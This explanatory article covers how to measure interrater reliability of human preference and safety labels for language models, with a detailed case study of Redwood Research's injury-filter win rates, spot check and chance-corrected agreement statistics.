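# Measuring interrater reliability of human preference labels in language-model safety data

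## How preference labels are collected, checked and compared

Interrater reliability is the extent to which different people, working independently, give the same labels to the same items. Linguists, psychologists and physicians have long measured it. It now matters in artificial intelligence because developers train and test language models on human judgements. A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and writes a continuation, called a completion. For most prompts, no formula can determine whether a completion is helpful or harmless, so developers pay raters to judge, who may be contractors, crowdworkers or their own staff. Raters usually make comparisons, in which they see two completions of the same prompt and say which is better, or that neither is. In safety projects they also label single texts, for instance as injurious or not.

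### From prompt to label

Most developers buy comparisons from vendors. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on training language models with human feedback, the developer and vendor first agree on written instructions, which are often long and cover many corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example of a contract worth about $500,000. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Little of this process is public, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and an account of the methods behind it.

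The largest recent public datasets come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them was built. The researchers took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, had two different models from a pool of 17 respond to each prompt, and removed potentially unsafe material. Three to five raters then judged each pair of responses independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the internet to check facts but could not consult a language model. More than 6,400 people took part, and the dataset contains 40,476 comparisons.

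In this invented example of a preference comparison, the prompt is "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more now?"

- Completion A: "Not yet. Wait at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours."
- Completion B: "I'm sorry your head still hurts, that sounds miserable! Headaches often come from dehydration or tension, so drink a large glass of water, dim the lights and try to rest. Yes, you can take two more tablets now, as paracetamol is gentle on the stomach. A cool cloth on the forehead may help too."

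Completion A is correct and B is not. The rater has perhaps a minute or two, and many more pairs to get through.

### Answer scales

What the rater can reply depends on the form.

| Scale | Answers on offer | What a rater who sees no difference can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A better; B better | Pick one anyway |
| Choice with a tie | A better; same quality; B better | Declare a tie |
| Choice with two kinds of tie | A better; equally good; equally bad; B better | Declare a tie and say of which kind |
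| Graded, with a midpoint | A much better; A slightly better; about the same; B slightly better; B much better | Choose the midpoint |
| Graded, without a midpoint | A much better; A better; A slightly better; B slightly better; B better; B much better | Lean slightly one way |

A rater's answer is decisive if the rater prefers completion A or B, and a tie if the rater prefers neither. Ties can be common. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight raters judged 96 pairs of responses and marked 39 of them "equally good". A forced-choice form would have turned those 39 into decisive answers, many of them presumably guesses that could not be told apart from real preferences in the data.

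Splitting the tie option in two preserves information that matters for safety. With a single option, raters would record a tie for two equally dangerous completions just as they would for two harmless ones of equal quality, yet a developer would want to know about the dangerous pair. A clear preference can hide the same problem because, as Lambert points out, the chosen completion is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Wang and colleagues used the six-point graded scale without a midpoint and added a separate option, "Neither response is valid". They then deleted every comparison for which at least one rater chose that option.

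Two groups of raters can also use the same scale differently. Most of the HelpSteer3 raters worked for the vendor Scale AI, and their averaged ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other. The multilingual raters worked for another vendor, Translated, and their averages cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or tacitly, to give stronger judgements. But the multilingual prompts came from an older source and may have been easier, so the vendor's effect is hard to separate from that of the prompts.

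### From label to use

In training, the label usually goes to a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which completion a rater would prefer. The reward model gives each completion a score R, and the usual formula, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets it out, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

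If the two completions have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Training raises the score of the completion the rater chose relative to the other. The developer then trains the language model to write completions that score highly. Training treats mistaken labels the same way as correct ones, so a reward model trained on enough labels like "B better" in the paracetamol case would learn to give higher scores to sympathetic but bad advice.

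The formula does not account for ties, and its basic form does not account for strength of preference either. Lambert notes that an early project collected answers on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal before training. Wang and colleagues averaged three answers per comparison and rounded the average to the nearest whole number. They published the comparisons that rounded to zero but left them out of reward-model training.

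Researchers also use comparisons to evaluate models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter that blocked story continuations in which a character came to harm. To find out whether the filter made the stories worse, they had raters compare filtered with unfiltered completions and pick the better one or mark them as the same quality. The win rate was the share of comparisons that the filtered completions won, counting a tie as half a win, so it would be 50% if filtering did not affect quality. For the final version of the filter, the win rate on 5,000 prompts was 49.4%, give or take 0.67 percentage points.

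The win rate of about 50% is reassuring only if the raters were paying attention. Raters who answered at random would also have produced that rate, with an equally narrow margin of error.

### Four ways to check a label

Suppose a rater looks at the paracetamol pair and answers "B better". The four usual ways to test such an answer differ in who supplies the second opinion.

Gold items are items whose answers the staff fix in advance to see whether a rater gives the same ones, either in an entrance test or during ordinary work. Ziegler and colleagues required their raters to match the staff's labels on ten story snippets. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends gold items for tasks with strict rules, but warns that staff need considerable time to prepare enough of them to represent the real data. The paracetamol pair would make a decent gold item because the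 correct dose is a matter of record, while a pair of competent poems about autumn would not. Staff can only write an answer key for pairs they are sure about, so a perfect score on gold comparisons is little evidence of how a rater handles close ones. An attention check is simpler and tests whether the rater is reading at all. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other odd behaviour.

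A spot check also compares raters' labels with staff judgments, but after the labeling is done. Staff draw a small sample of finished labels and decide whether each is right. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a study of 591 papers that introduce text datasets, calls this manual inspection and strongly recommends it for every finished dataset. The error rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of items inspected. The check can be lenient, because for ambiguous items Klie and colleagues would have the inspector judge whether the label makes sense at all, and an inspector can accept many labels they would never have given on their own. Repeating the review does not fix this. Scale AI put every label in NVIDIA's first *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset through at least two human reviews, but a review measures interrater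 reliability only if the reviewer labels the item afresh, without seeing the first answer.

In double labelling, two raters label the same item without knowing each other's answer, and the project counts the matches. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, describe the practice as part of content analysis, a method with a long history in the social sciences and humanities. Researchers write a labelling scheme and train people to use it. Those people independently label at least some of the same items, and the team computes a reliability figure before settling disagreements by vote or discussion. If the team computed the figure afterwards, it would no longer measure how often the raters agreed independently.

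For each comparison in HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that were closest together, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart on the scale. They report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 on the remaining data, where 1 would be perfect, and credit the filtering for part of that. The figure is a fair description of the released labels but a poor predictor of agreement between two new raters from the same workforce, which is presumably lower.

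The last check measures self-consistency, which is whether a rater gives the same answer when staff show her an item again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge 75 comparisons again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same completion in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample was small, but the result led the researchers to keep only clear preferences for training and testing their reward model, which left 291 of 821 pairs. Raters who cannot reproduce their own answers after three days are also unlikely to agree reliably with each other.

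### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Raters are reliable if they agree with one another, and accurate if they agree with a reference, such as an answer key written by experts. Labels are valid if they capture what the project set out to measure, such as harm, honesty or usefulness. A project can score well on one of these properties and fail another. Usage varies, and Klie and colleagues follow an older tradition that treats accuracy as a kind of reliability.

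*Play Favorites* (2025) reports how often its raters agreed with each other separately from how accurate they were. It measures accuracy against a separate team of experts, who gave three ratings to each item in a subset. A rating counts as accurate if it falls between the lowest and highest of the three expert ratings. This rule is lenient because the accepted range widens as the experts disagree more.

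Klie and colleagues note that validity cannot be tested directly, only approached through proxies such as agreement. Geiger and colleagues recount a case that shows how badly agreement can mislead. A research team claimed to have trained a system to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its pictures of criminals were mugshots, and its other pictures came from professional networking profiles. Two people checking the labels against the source of each photograph would have agreed every time, but critics argued that the system had learned to detect smiles.

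Something similar can happen with the paracetamol pair. Two raters independently find B warmer and more thorough, don't question the dose, and answer "B better". Double labelling records this as agreement, and if the same raters were asked again next week, each would probably repeat their answer. Only a gold item, or a spot check by someone who knows the dosing rule, would catch the mistake, and staff who also favour fuller answers might still miss it.

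The best-known shared preference of this kind is for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence from several collection projects that raters tend to choose the longer completion, that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and that training then greatly amplifies a slight skew in the labels. This preference can lead raters to choose less accurate completions. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers searched a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic for labels that seemed to be driven by a preference for length. Among the 100 most suspicious, the chosen completion often contained factual errors and the rejected one was relatively more accurate. Because those 100 were selected for being suspicious, they can't show how common the problem is in the whole dataset.

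A preference for longer texts is not necessarily a mistake, however. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the effect of length in legal writing. The researchers took 300 pairs in which one text was known to be of higher quality, regenerated the weaker text to reverse which of the two was longer, and asked returning raters to judge again. Under a modelling assumption, they estimate that about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better text was associated with length. They do not call all of this bias, because a good legal answer covers exceptions and edge cases, which makes it longer.

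The clearest evidence on whether preference labels measure safety comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons by clinicians who also scored each answer on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness than the rejected one by the clinician's own scores. It was worse in 4.0% and level in the other 42%. Where both answers were safe, it was reasonable to choose on clarity or completeness. For the most part the clinicians were not making errors, because they had been asked for their overall preference. A developer who treats those preferences as safety labels is using them to answer a different question. Elhassan and colleagues add that more votes would make the ranking of models more certain but would not make it a ranking of safety.

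### Raw agreement and the role of chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, defines it as the number of agreed items divided by the total. Here are two imaginary raters who have each judged the same 20 comparisons under forced choice:

| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: B better | Total |
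|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A better | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Rater 1: B better | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 7 + 7 = 14 of the 20 comparisons, so raw agreement is 70%. The other six are reversals, in which the raters prefer opposite completions. If the form allowed ties, the raters could also disagree more mildly, with one choosing a completion and the other marking a tie.

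A raw agreement of 70% can be impressive on one form and worthless on another, because how often raters would agree without reading anything depends on the task. If Rater 2 tossed a coin for each of the 20 comparisons, she would still match Rater 1 on about ten, so chance agreement is about 50%. If raters must say whether a text is harmful and nearly all the texts are harmless, two people who click "harmless" every time without looking will agree perfectly. If the form has five answers and both raters pick at random, with equal probability, they will match only one time in five on average.

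Statisticians deal with this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. For the table above, with an expected agreement of 0.50, the result is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all have this form but differ in how they calculate expected agreement.

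Correcting for chance lowers published agreement figures in the same way. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of model-written research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the chance-corrected value was 0.428. Together, these figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about one half.

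Researchers disagree about whether to report raw agreement. Klie and colleagues discourage it, especially as the only measure, while James considers it a useful baseline beside a chance-corrected statistic. The case for reporting both is strongest when nearly all the answers are the same, as in *PairPref* (2026). Two raters checked whether 200 pairs of test situations met the researchers' requirements. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5%. Because the answers were so one-sided, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, and the corrected value was exactly 0. Both figures are correct, because the raters agreed on 199 pairs but disagreed on the only pair that either of them rejected.

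## Redwood Research's spot check of 100 completion comparisons

Redwood Research based its claim that its injury filter did not make stories worse on preference labels. The project's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, later explained publicly how thoroughly the team had checked those labels. Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write the fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each new sentence was to describe someone being injured. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a set threshold and generated another until one passed.

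A stricter threshold lets through fewer descriptions of injury but also rejects more harmless sentences. A classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler told Filan that the team therefore had to measure quality as well. Safety researchers call the usefulness lost to a safety measure its alignment tax, and Redwood wanted to know whether its filter had one.

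The accuracy of the quality labels mattered for the headline result. About 2.4% of the generator's completions were injurious before filtering. Even the baseline classifier, which wasn't trained on examples written to fool it, reduced that to about 0.003%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict thresholds they could set without noticeably hurting quality. If the quality labels were poor, the filter would still block injuries just as well, but nobody would know how much it reduced the quality of the completions.

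The instructions for judging quality were loose. The team wrote a definition of injury with edge cases and examples. For quality, it gave contractors 30 examples and a few bullet points asking for a reasonable, grammatical continuation that made sense as part of the story. Filan said this seemed strikingly subjective. Ziegler agreed, but said the exact measure didn't much matter at this stage as long as the team was consistent with it. That is a fair defence, but it makes consistency the most important property to check.

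### How the team scored quality

Redwood used comparisons because raters differ in how generously they hand out absolute scores. If μ is the result of one comparison (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), the win rate is an average of averages:

Q = (1/N) Σₙ (1/Mₙ) Σₘ μₙₘ

Here N is the number of prompts and Mₙ is the number of comparisons for prompt n. Averaging within each prompt first gives a prompt with 100 comparisons the same weight as a prompt with four.

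To choose the thresholds, the team needed win rates for many possible settings, and collecting new human comparisons for each would have been slow. Instead, they had contractors compare one set of completion pairs drawn from the unfiltered generator. They could reuse these comparisons for any threshold by averaging the scores of the completions that the classifier would have passed.

Suppose a prompt has four pairs and the classifier passes five of the eight completions. If one of the five won its comparison, two tied and two lost, the prompt scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 40%. A prompt with no passing completion scores zero.

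Some prompts, such as one set in the middle of a sword fight, rarely yield a completion that passes a strict classifier, so they needed more pairs. The team estimated the share r of completions that scored below a very strict cut-off of 0.07% and set the number of pairs at log(0.1) / log(1 − r), which gives a 90% chance of at least one acceptable completion. They used a minimum of 4 pairs and a maximum of 100. Four pairs are enough if half the completions pass, and about 45 are needed if 5% pass.

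The team then picked the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%. That rule produced thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, far below the 5% used while collecting adversarial examples. Since the team used the same human answers for every setting, any errors in them affected the thresholds of all four classifiers it evaluated.

For the final evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues compared one filtered and one unfiltered completion for each of 5,000 new prompts per classifier. The four win rates were between 49.2% and 49.6%, with margins of about ±0.7 percentage points. They had set the thresholds to produce win rates of roughly 49%, so the final evaluation mainly confirmed that the thresholds worked as intended.

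Contractors judged only some of those 5,000 comparisons. If the unfiltered completion also passed the classifier, the team recorded a tie without asking a contractor. This is sound because both completions then come from the same pool of acceptable sentences, so neither can have an advantage on average. The classifiers rejected only about 30% of random snippets, which implies roughly 3,500 automatic ties and 1,500 comparisons judged by contractors.

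Redwood did not publish the split between decisive answers and automatic ties, but the reported margins are consistent with about 1,500 decisive answers and 3,500 ties. That split would give a margin of just under 0.8 points, while 5,000 decisive answers would give about 1.4, twice what the team reported. With that split, the final classifier's overall win rate of 49.4% means the filtered completion must have won about 48% of the comparisons that contractors judged, so raters slightly preferred the unfiltered completion when the filter changed the output.

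### A question about random answers

A reader of Redwood's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked how the team knew that the contractors weren't answering at random or confused about the task. The reader also asked whether contractors agreed when they had seen the same completions.

Ziegler, who posts there as dmz, replied that the vendor, Surge, had run internal audits on all the quality data. Redwood's staff had also checked 100 random comparisons from an earlier round, and the answers "seemed reasonable". The staff disagreed with five of them. In four of the five, one side had answered "equally good" or "equally bad" while the other preferred one completion, so how serious the disagreements are depends partly on how ties are scored. Another ten looked "a bit borderline". Ziegler added that the team had no interrater reliability figures but that they would be useful.

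He reported no results from Surge's audits, so they give outsiders little evidence. A vendor's audit may consist of gold items, a review of finished labels, or a check for implausibly fast answers, and these would catch quite different problems.

A commenter in the same thread suggested running the filtered generator on standard benchmarks, such as reading-comprehension questions with known answers, to see whether its performance dropped. This would have required no raters. dmz was doubtful because the classifier had been trained only on short story snippets written by a particular generator. It might do badly on a benchmark because the text was unfamiliar, or do fine because benchmark questions rarely mention injuries. Neither result would reveal much about the stories, for which the contractors' comparisons remained the main evidence.

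### The range around five in a hundred

Five disagreements in 100 is an error rate of 5% in the sample. The rate in the whole round could be higher or lower, since another random 100 would probably have turned up three, or eight. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For a small proportion the usual choice is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

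In this formula, p is the observed proportion, n is the number of items checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.7% to 9.3%. Its upper limit is too low because the formula is inaccurate when the count is small.

If the ten borderline cases also count as disagreements, the total is 15 and the interval runs from 9.3% to 23.3%. Redwood did not publish either interval; both are calculated from the counts in Ziegler's reply.

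The borderline cases therefore matter about as much as the size of the sample. If staff had checked 400 comparisons and disagreed with 20, the interval would have narrowed to between 3.3% and 7.6%, but they would still have needed to decide beforehand whether a borderline answer is an error. The ten may have been close calls on which either answer was acceptable, or pairs on which the staff member would have answered differently if she had been answering from scratch.

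The calculation also assumes that the 100 comparisons are independent draws from the round. Ziegler calls them random, but if a few contractors supplied most of the answers, errors would cluster and the true range would be somewhat wider.

### Did the staff see the contractors' answers first?

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the staff caught every wrong answer in the sample. Whether they did depends on how they carried out the review, which Ziegler does not describe.

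A staff member who sees that the contractor chose A may read both sentences with that answer in mind and notice what is good about A. If the screen had shown B, she might have found reasons for B instead. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, is strongest when the evidence is weak, and most pairs of story sentences offer rather weak evidence. Reviewers also tend to ask whether another person's answer is defensible, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have given the same answer themselves.

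Reviewers can report far fewer disagreements when they see the contractor's answers than when they work blind. For example, a staff member working blind might disagree with the contractor on 30 of 100 pairs. If she saw the contractor's answers, she might overturn only those that seemed clearly wrong, perhaps one in six, and report five disagreements. Five disagreements from a blind reviewer would be much stronger evidence of agreement.

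Ziegler's wording and the size of the figure suggest, but don't prove, that the staff saw the answers before judging the comparisons themselves. He says that the comparisons seemed reasonable, and "borderline" is a natural label for an answer that a reviewer has seen and is willing to accept. Filan observed that a story has many continuations of about the same quality, unlike the game of Go, where good moves are hard to find, and Ziegler agreed. Two people judging such pairs independently should therefore differ often. The experts who compared research reports in a study mentioned earlier agreed 71.4% of the time. Research reports differ from fan fiction, but blind agreement of 95% on two loosely specified, often interchangeable sentences would still be surprising.

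Whether the check was blind matters because a blind check would have given an upper limit on how often contractors disagreed with each other. If contractors differ from the staff's independent answers on 5% of comparisons, two contractors can differ from each other on at most 10%, because wherever they differ, at least one of them must also differ from the staff. At the top of the first interval, 11.2%, the limit is about 22%. Counting the borderline cases as disagreements gives a limit of 30%, or about 47% at the top of the second interval.

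These ceilings don't hold if the staff saw the contractors' answers. They assume that the staff have a fixed answer for each pair, but a reviewer influenced by what the contractor chose might accept A from one contractor and B from another on the same pair. Both contractors could then pass the check while disagreeing completely. Redwood had two contractors label every snippet in its injury test set, but for the quality comparisons it had only the staff review.

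### An earlier round and unnamed raters

The 100 comparisons came from "an earlier round of data", which could refer to at least two rounds in the project. One was an early quality evaluation that the team used to choose provisional thresholds. Another was the reusable set behind the 48% rule. If the staff checked the reusable set, their review covers the answers used to set the final thresholds, but not those used to calculate the published win rates.

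Good labels in one round are decent evidence of good labels in the next if the vendor, instructions and raters stay the same, but the pairs changed. In the reusable set, both completions came straight from the generator. In the final evaluation, contractors saw only pairs in which the classifier had accepted one completion and rejected the other, because pairs in which both passed were automatically counted as ties. Rejected sentences are presumably more violent on average, so a rater's preference for dramatic or calm writing would have influenced those answers more.

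The instructions for the final evaluation also told contractors to answer "Equally Good" or "Equally Bad" only if they truly couldn't decide. Raters will differ in how soon they give up. One may declare a tie after ten seconds while another keeps looking for a slight preference, though both are following the instruction as they understand it. Four of the five disagreements in the earlier round were of roughly this kind.

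A pooled sample of 100 cannot identify careless contractors. Suppose 20 contractors each supplied an equal share of the data, so the sample includes about five comparisons from each. If one of them clicked at random, staff would expect two or three of her five answers to be wrong. If the other contractors made the remaining two or three errors, the total would be five, the same as Ziegler reported. That total could also arise if every contractor erred on 5% of pairs. The remedies differ, because a project can drop a careless contractor but has to rewrite unclear instructions.

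One careless contractor in 20 would have mattered little for Redwood's purpose, because the team only wanted an average. We can calculate how much carelessness would make that average unreliable.

### How random answers pull the win rate towards 50%

Raters who clicked at random would have produced the result the team hoped for, and even partly careless raters would have moved the win rate toward it.

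Say that a share e of the contractors' answers is random, and that the rest reflect careful judgement. Provided the filtered completion is equally likely to appear in either position on the screen, random answers give it a win rate of 50%. Careful answers give it the true win rate. The observed rate is the mixture:

observed = e × 0.5 + (1 − e) × true = 0.5 + (1 − e)(true − 0.5)

Random answers therefore shrink the distance from 50% by the factor 1 − e. The automatic ties do not upset this, because they add nothing to the distance in the first place. (The few prompts that counted as automatic losses, 13 of 5,000 at most, make a negligible difference.) To recover the true rate, divide the observed distance by 1 − e:

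true = 0.5 + (observed − 0.5) / (1 − e)

Redwood did not publish this correction. Applied to the lowest of its four win rates, and to the 48% floor in its rule, it gives these values:

| Share of random answers | True win rate if 49.2% observed | True win rate if 48% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| 50% | 48.4% | 46.0% |
| 75% | 46.8% | 42.0% |

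If half the answers were random, an observed win rate of 48% would mean a true rate of 46%, and the team would have accepted twice the loss of quality it meant to allow. It would also have chosen thresholds that were too strict for its own standard, since noisy answers make a damaging threshold look harmless. Those thresholds would have blocked more injuries but reduced quality by more than the win rate showed.

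The confidence interval does not account for this. It measures how much the win rate would vary if the team repeated the evaluation with similar raters, and careless raters would again produce results near 50%. If half the answers were random, correcting for them would double both the win rate's distance from 50% and its margin of error. The lowest published result, 49.2% ± 0.73 points, would become 48.4% ± about 1.5 points, so a true rate as low as 46.9% would still fit the data.

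Still, the published win rates are fairly robust to random answers. They are so close to 50% that correcting for moderate noise would barely change them. More than 60% of the contractors' answers would have to be random for the true rate behind the lowest published figure to be below 48%, and more than 70% for the same to be true of the final classifier's 49.4%.

The spot check makes it unlikely that half the answers were random in the round that staff sampled. A random choice between A and B contradicts a clear staff judgement about half the time, and more often if the contractor can also pick a tie. If half the answers had been random, staff should have objected to at least 25 of the 100. The probability of finding five or fewer would be under one in a million. Even if the borderline cases are counted, the probability of finding 15 or fewer would be only about 1%.

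The check also gives a rough upper bound on the noise. The first interval's upper end was a disagreement rate of 11.2%. If all those disagreements came from random answers, and random answers are wrong half the time, at most about 22% of answers were random. Correcting for that barely changes the lowest win rate, from 49.2% to 49.0%.

If the staff saw the contractors' choices, anchoring would have made them miss some bad answers, so this ceiling would be too low. If they missed half of the wrong answers, up to about 45% of answers could be random, and the corrected win rate would be about 48.5%, which is still a small loss. Lenient reviewers are also most likely to accept mistakes on pairs where the two sentences are nearly equal, and random answers to those pairs barely distort the average. However, these mistakes could still hide a small, widespread loss of quality, because it would consist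 of slight preferences across many close pairs.

There are independent reasons to believe that the true rate was near 50%. One is the point about interchangeable continuations. Ziegler also told Filan that judging only one sentence ahead was perhaps an easy test, and that a filter might reduce quality more over a whole story. And because of an early mistake in sorting the data, the team trained the generator largely on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged that this may have made its writing worse than necessary, and so easier to match. These reasons make the result more believable for single sentences of fan fiction, but less informative about harder tasks. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that the small loss of quality may be specific to this task.

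The reader's other worry was that contractors had misunderstood the task. The noise formula doesn't cover this, because people who share a misunderstanding tend to err in the same direction. If contractors had taken "quality" to mean pleasantness, for example, they would have favoured the less violent sentence, and the filter would have looked better than it was. They would also have agreed with one another, like the two raters who missed the wrong paracetamol dose. The staff knew what they had meant by quality, so their 100 comparisons were better for detecting this kind of misunderstanding than a second contractor's would have been.

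## Redwood's double-labelled injury data and the correction for chance agreement

Redwood had no interrater figures for its quality comparisons, but they can be estimated for the injury labels from the same project. To train and test the injury classifier, contractors read snippets, each a three-sentence prompt with its one-sentence completion, and said whether the completion contained an injury. Two contractors independently labelled every snippet in the test set, and Ziegler and colleagues report how many times their answers differed. They don't report a chance-corrected coefficient, but the counts are enough to estimate one.

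### How contractors labelled injuries

Labellers answered a much more specific question than "which completion is better?". A completion counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

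Redwood recruited its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork, the vendor Surge and a Facebook post. More than 100 people contributed labels, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the total. Contractors had to pass the ten-item gold test, and Redwood audited their work afterwards.

Agreement can't be calculated for most of the training data, because 89% of training snippets received only one label. The team treated "Unsure" as injurious and repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training to make up for their rarity. A mistaken "Yes" therefore weighed more than a mistaken "No", and one contractor's error could count five times. This made the classifier overcautious, which is the safer direction for a filter to err in.

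The test set needed more care because its errors would directly affect the published miss rate. Whenever the two contractors disagreed about a snippet, a trusted auditor adjudicated by giving a third, deciding label. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, test-set raters could answer only "Yes" or "No". This simplifies the arithmetic, but raters who would have said "Unsure" had to choose one or the other, and Ziegler and colleagues write that many borderline adversarial snippets were labelled "Yes" as a result.

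### 391 disputes in 100,000 snippets

The contractors disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary snippets, or 0.391%. They also disagreed on 351 adversarial snippets, which other contractors had rewritten to get an injury past the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues give the disagreement rate on adversarial snippets as 10.2%.

Raw agreement on the ordinary snippets was therefore 99.6%. Agreement would be high even by chance, because only 2,447 of them (2.4%) were injurious by their final labels. If two contractors each answered "Yes" to a random 2.4% of the snippets without reading them, both would say "No" about 95% of the time and both would say "Yes" about 0.06% of the time, so they would agree on roughly 95% of the test set.

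Raters labelling at random, at the same rates as the contractors, would have disagreed on about 4,770 snippets, but the contractors disagreed on only 391. The random raters would also have agreed on only about 60 injurious snippets, while the contractors agreed on more than 2,000. Subtracting the ratio of actual to expected disagreements from 1 gives 1 − 391/4,770, or about 0.92, which is approximately Cohen's kappa.

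### Three ways to set expected agreement

Kappa, alpha and AC1 differ only in how they calculate expected agreement. Nobody observes this quantity, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. It follows from an assumption about how people would label if they had nothing to agree about.

For a yes/no label, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that the first and second rater label "Yes", and let p be the average of p₁ and p₂.

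**Cohen's kappa** assumes that each rater keeps her own rate of "Yes" answers but hands them out at random. The raters then match if both say "Yes" or both say "No":

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If both rates equal p, expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². For the ordinary snippets, p is 0.0245, so expected agreement is 0.0006 + 0.9517 = 0.9523. Kappa is (0.9961 − 0.9523) / (1 − 0.9523) = 0.92.

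**Krippendorff's alpha** ignores who gave which label. It puts all M labels into one pool and asks how often two labels would differ if someone drew them at random, without putting the first one back:

expected disagreement = M/(M − 1) × 2p(1 − p)

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

With 200,066 labels, the factor M/(M − 1) makes no visible difference, and alpha is also 0.92. The factor matters in small samples: for the two imaginary raters who judged 20 comparisons in the first section, kappa was 0.40 and alpha would be 0.415. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing labels. More precisely, as Menzner and Leidner show, alpha matches the version of kappa that pools the raters' rates, apart from the factor M/(M − 1).

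**Gwet's AC1** starts from a different picture, in which raters know the answer for most items and guess on the rest. Two people who guess between two answers match half the time. The statistician Kilem Gwet estimates the share of guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Half of that is the expected agreement:

expected = 2p(1 − p)

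For the ordinary snippets, the expected chance agreement is 0.048 under AC1 and 0.952 under kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.9961 − 0.0477) / (1 − 0.0477) = 0.996. With two categories, the expected chance agreement under AC1 equals the expected chance disagreement under pooled kappa, so the formulas coincide only when p is one half.

These are the results for both sets of snippets:

| | Ordinary snippets | Adversarial snippets |
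|---|---|---|
| Share injurious | 2.4% | 84% |
| Raw agreement | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Expected agreement, kappa and alpha | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| Expected agreement, AC1 | 4.8% | 26.9% |
| Kappa (and alpha) | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| AC1 | 0.996 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on "Yes" | 92% | 94% |
| Agreement on "No" | 99.8% | 68% |

### How far to trust the estimates

The calculation assumes that the two contractors on each snippet said "Yes" equally often. Redwood did not publish their separate rates, and it drew its pairs from a large workforce, so there was no fixed "first rater". The assumption is harmless here because kappa would stay at 0.92 even if the first contractor had said "Yes" and the second "No" in all 391 disagreements.

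The calculation also takes p from the final, adjudicated labels because the raw ones are not public. If the auditor had decided every dispute the same way, kappa for the ordinary snippets would lie between 0.91 and 0.92. The calculation leaves out "Unsure" answers, which doesn't affect the result for the ordinary snippets because their raters couldn't answer "Unsure".

The adversarial estimate is much less certain because the published numbers are inconsistent. If 351 disputes are 10.2% of the total, there were about 3,440 snippets, but the paper's table of datasets lists 1,584 adversarial test snippets. If all 351 disputes came from those, the contractors would have disagreed on 22% of them, kappa would fall to 0.18, and AC1 would be 0.70.

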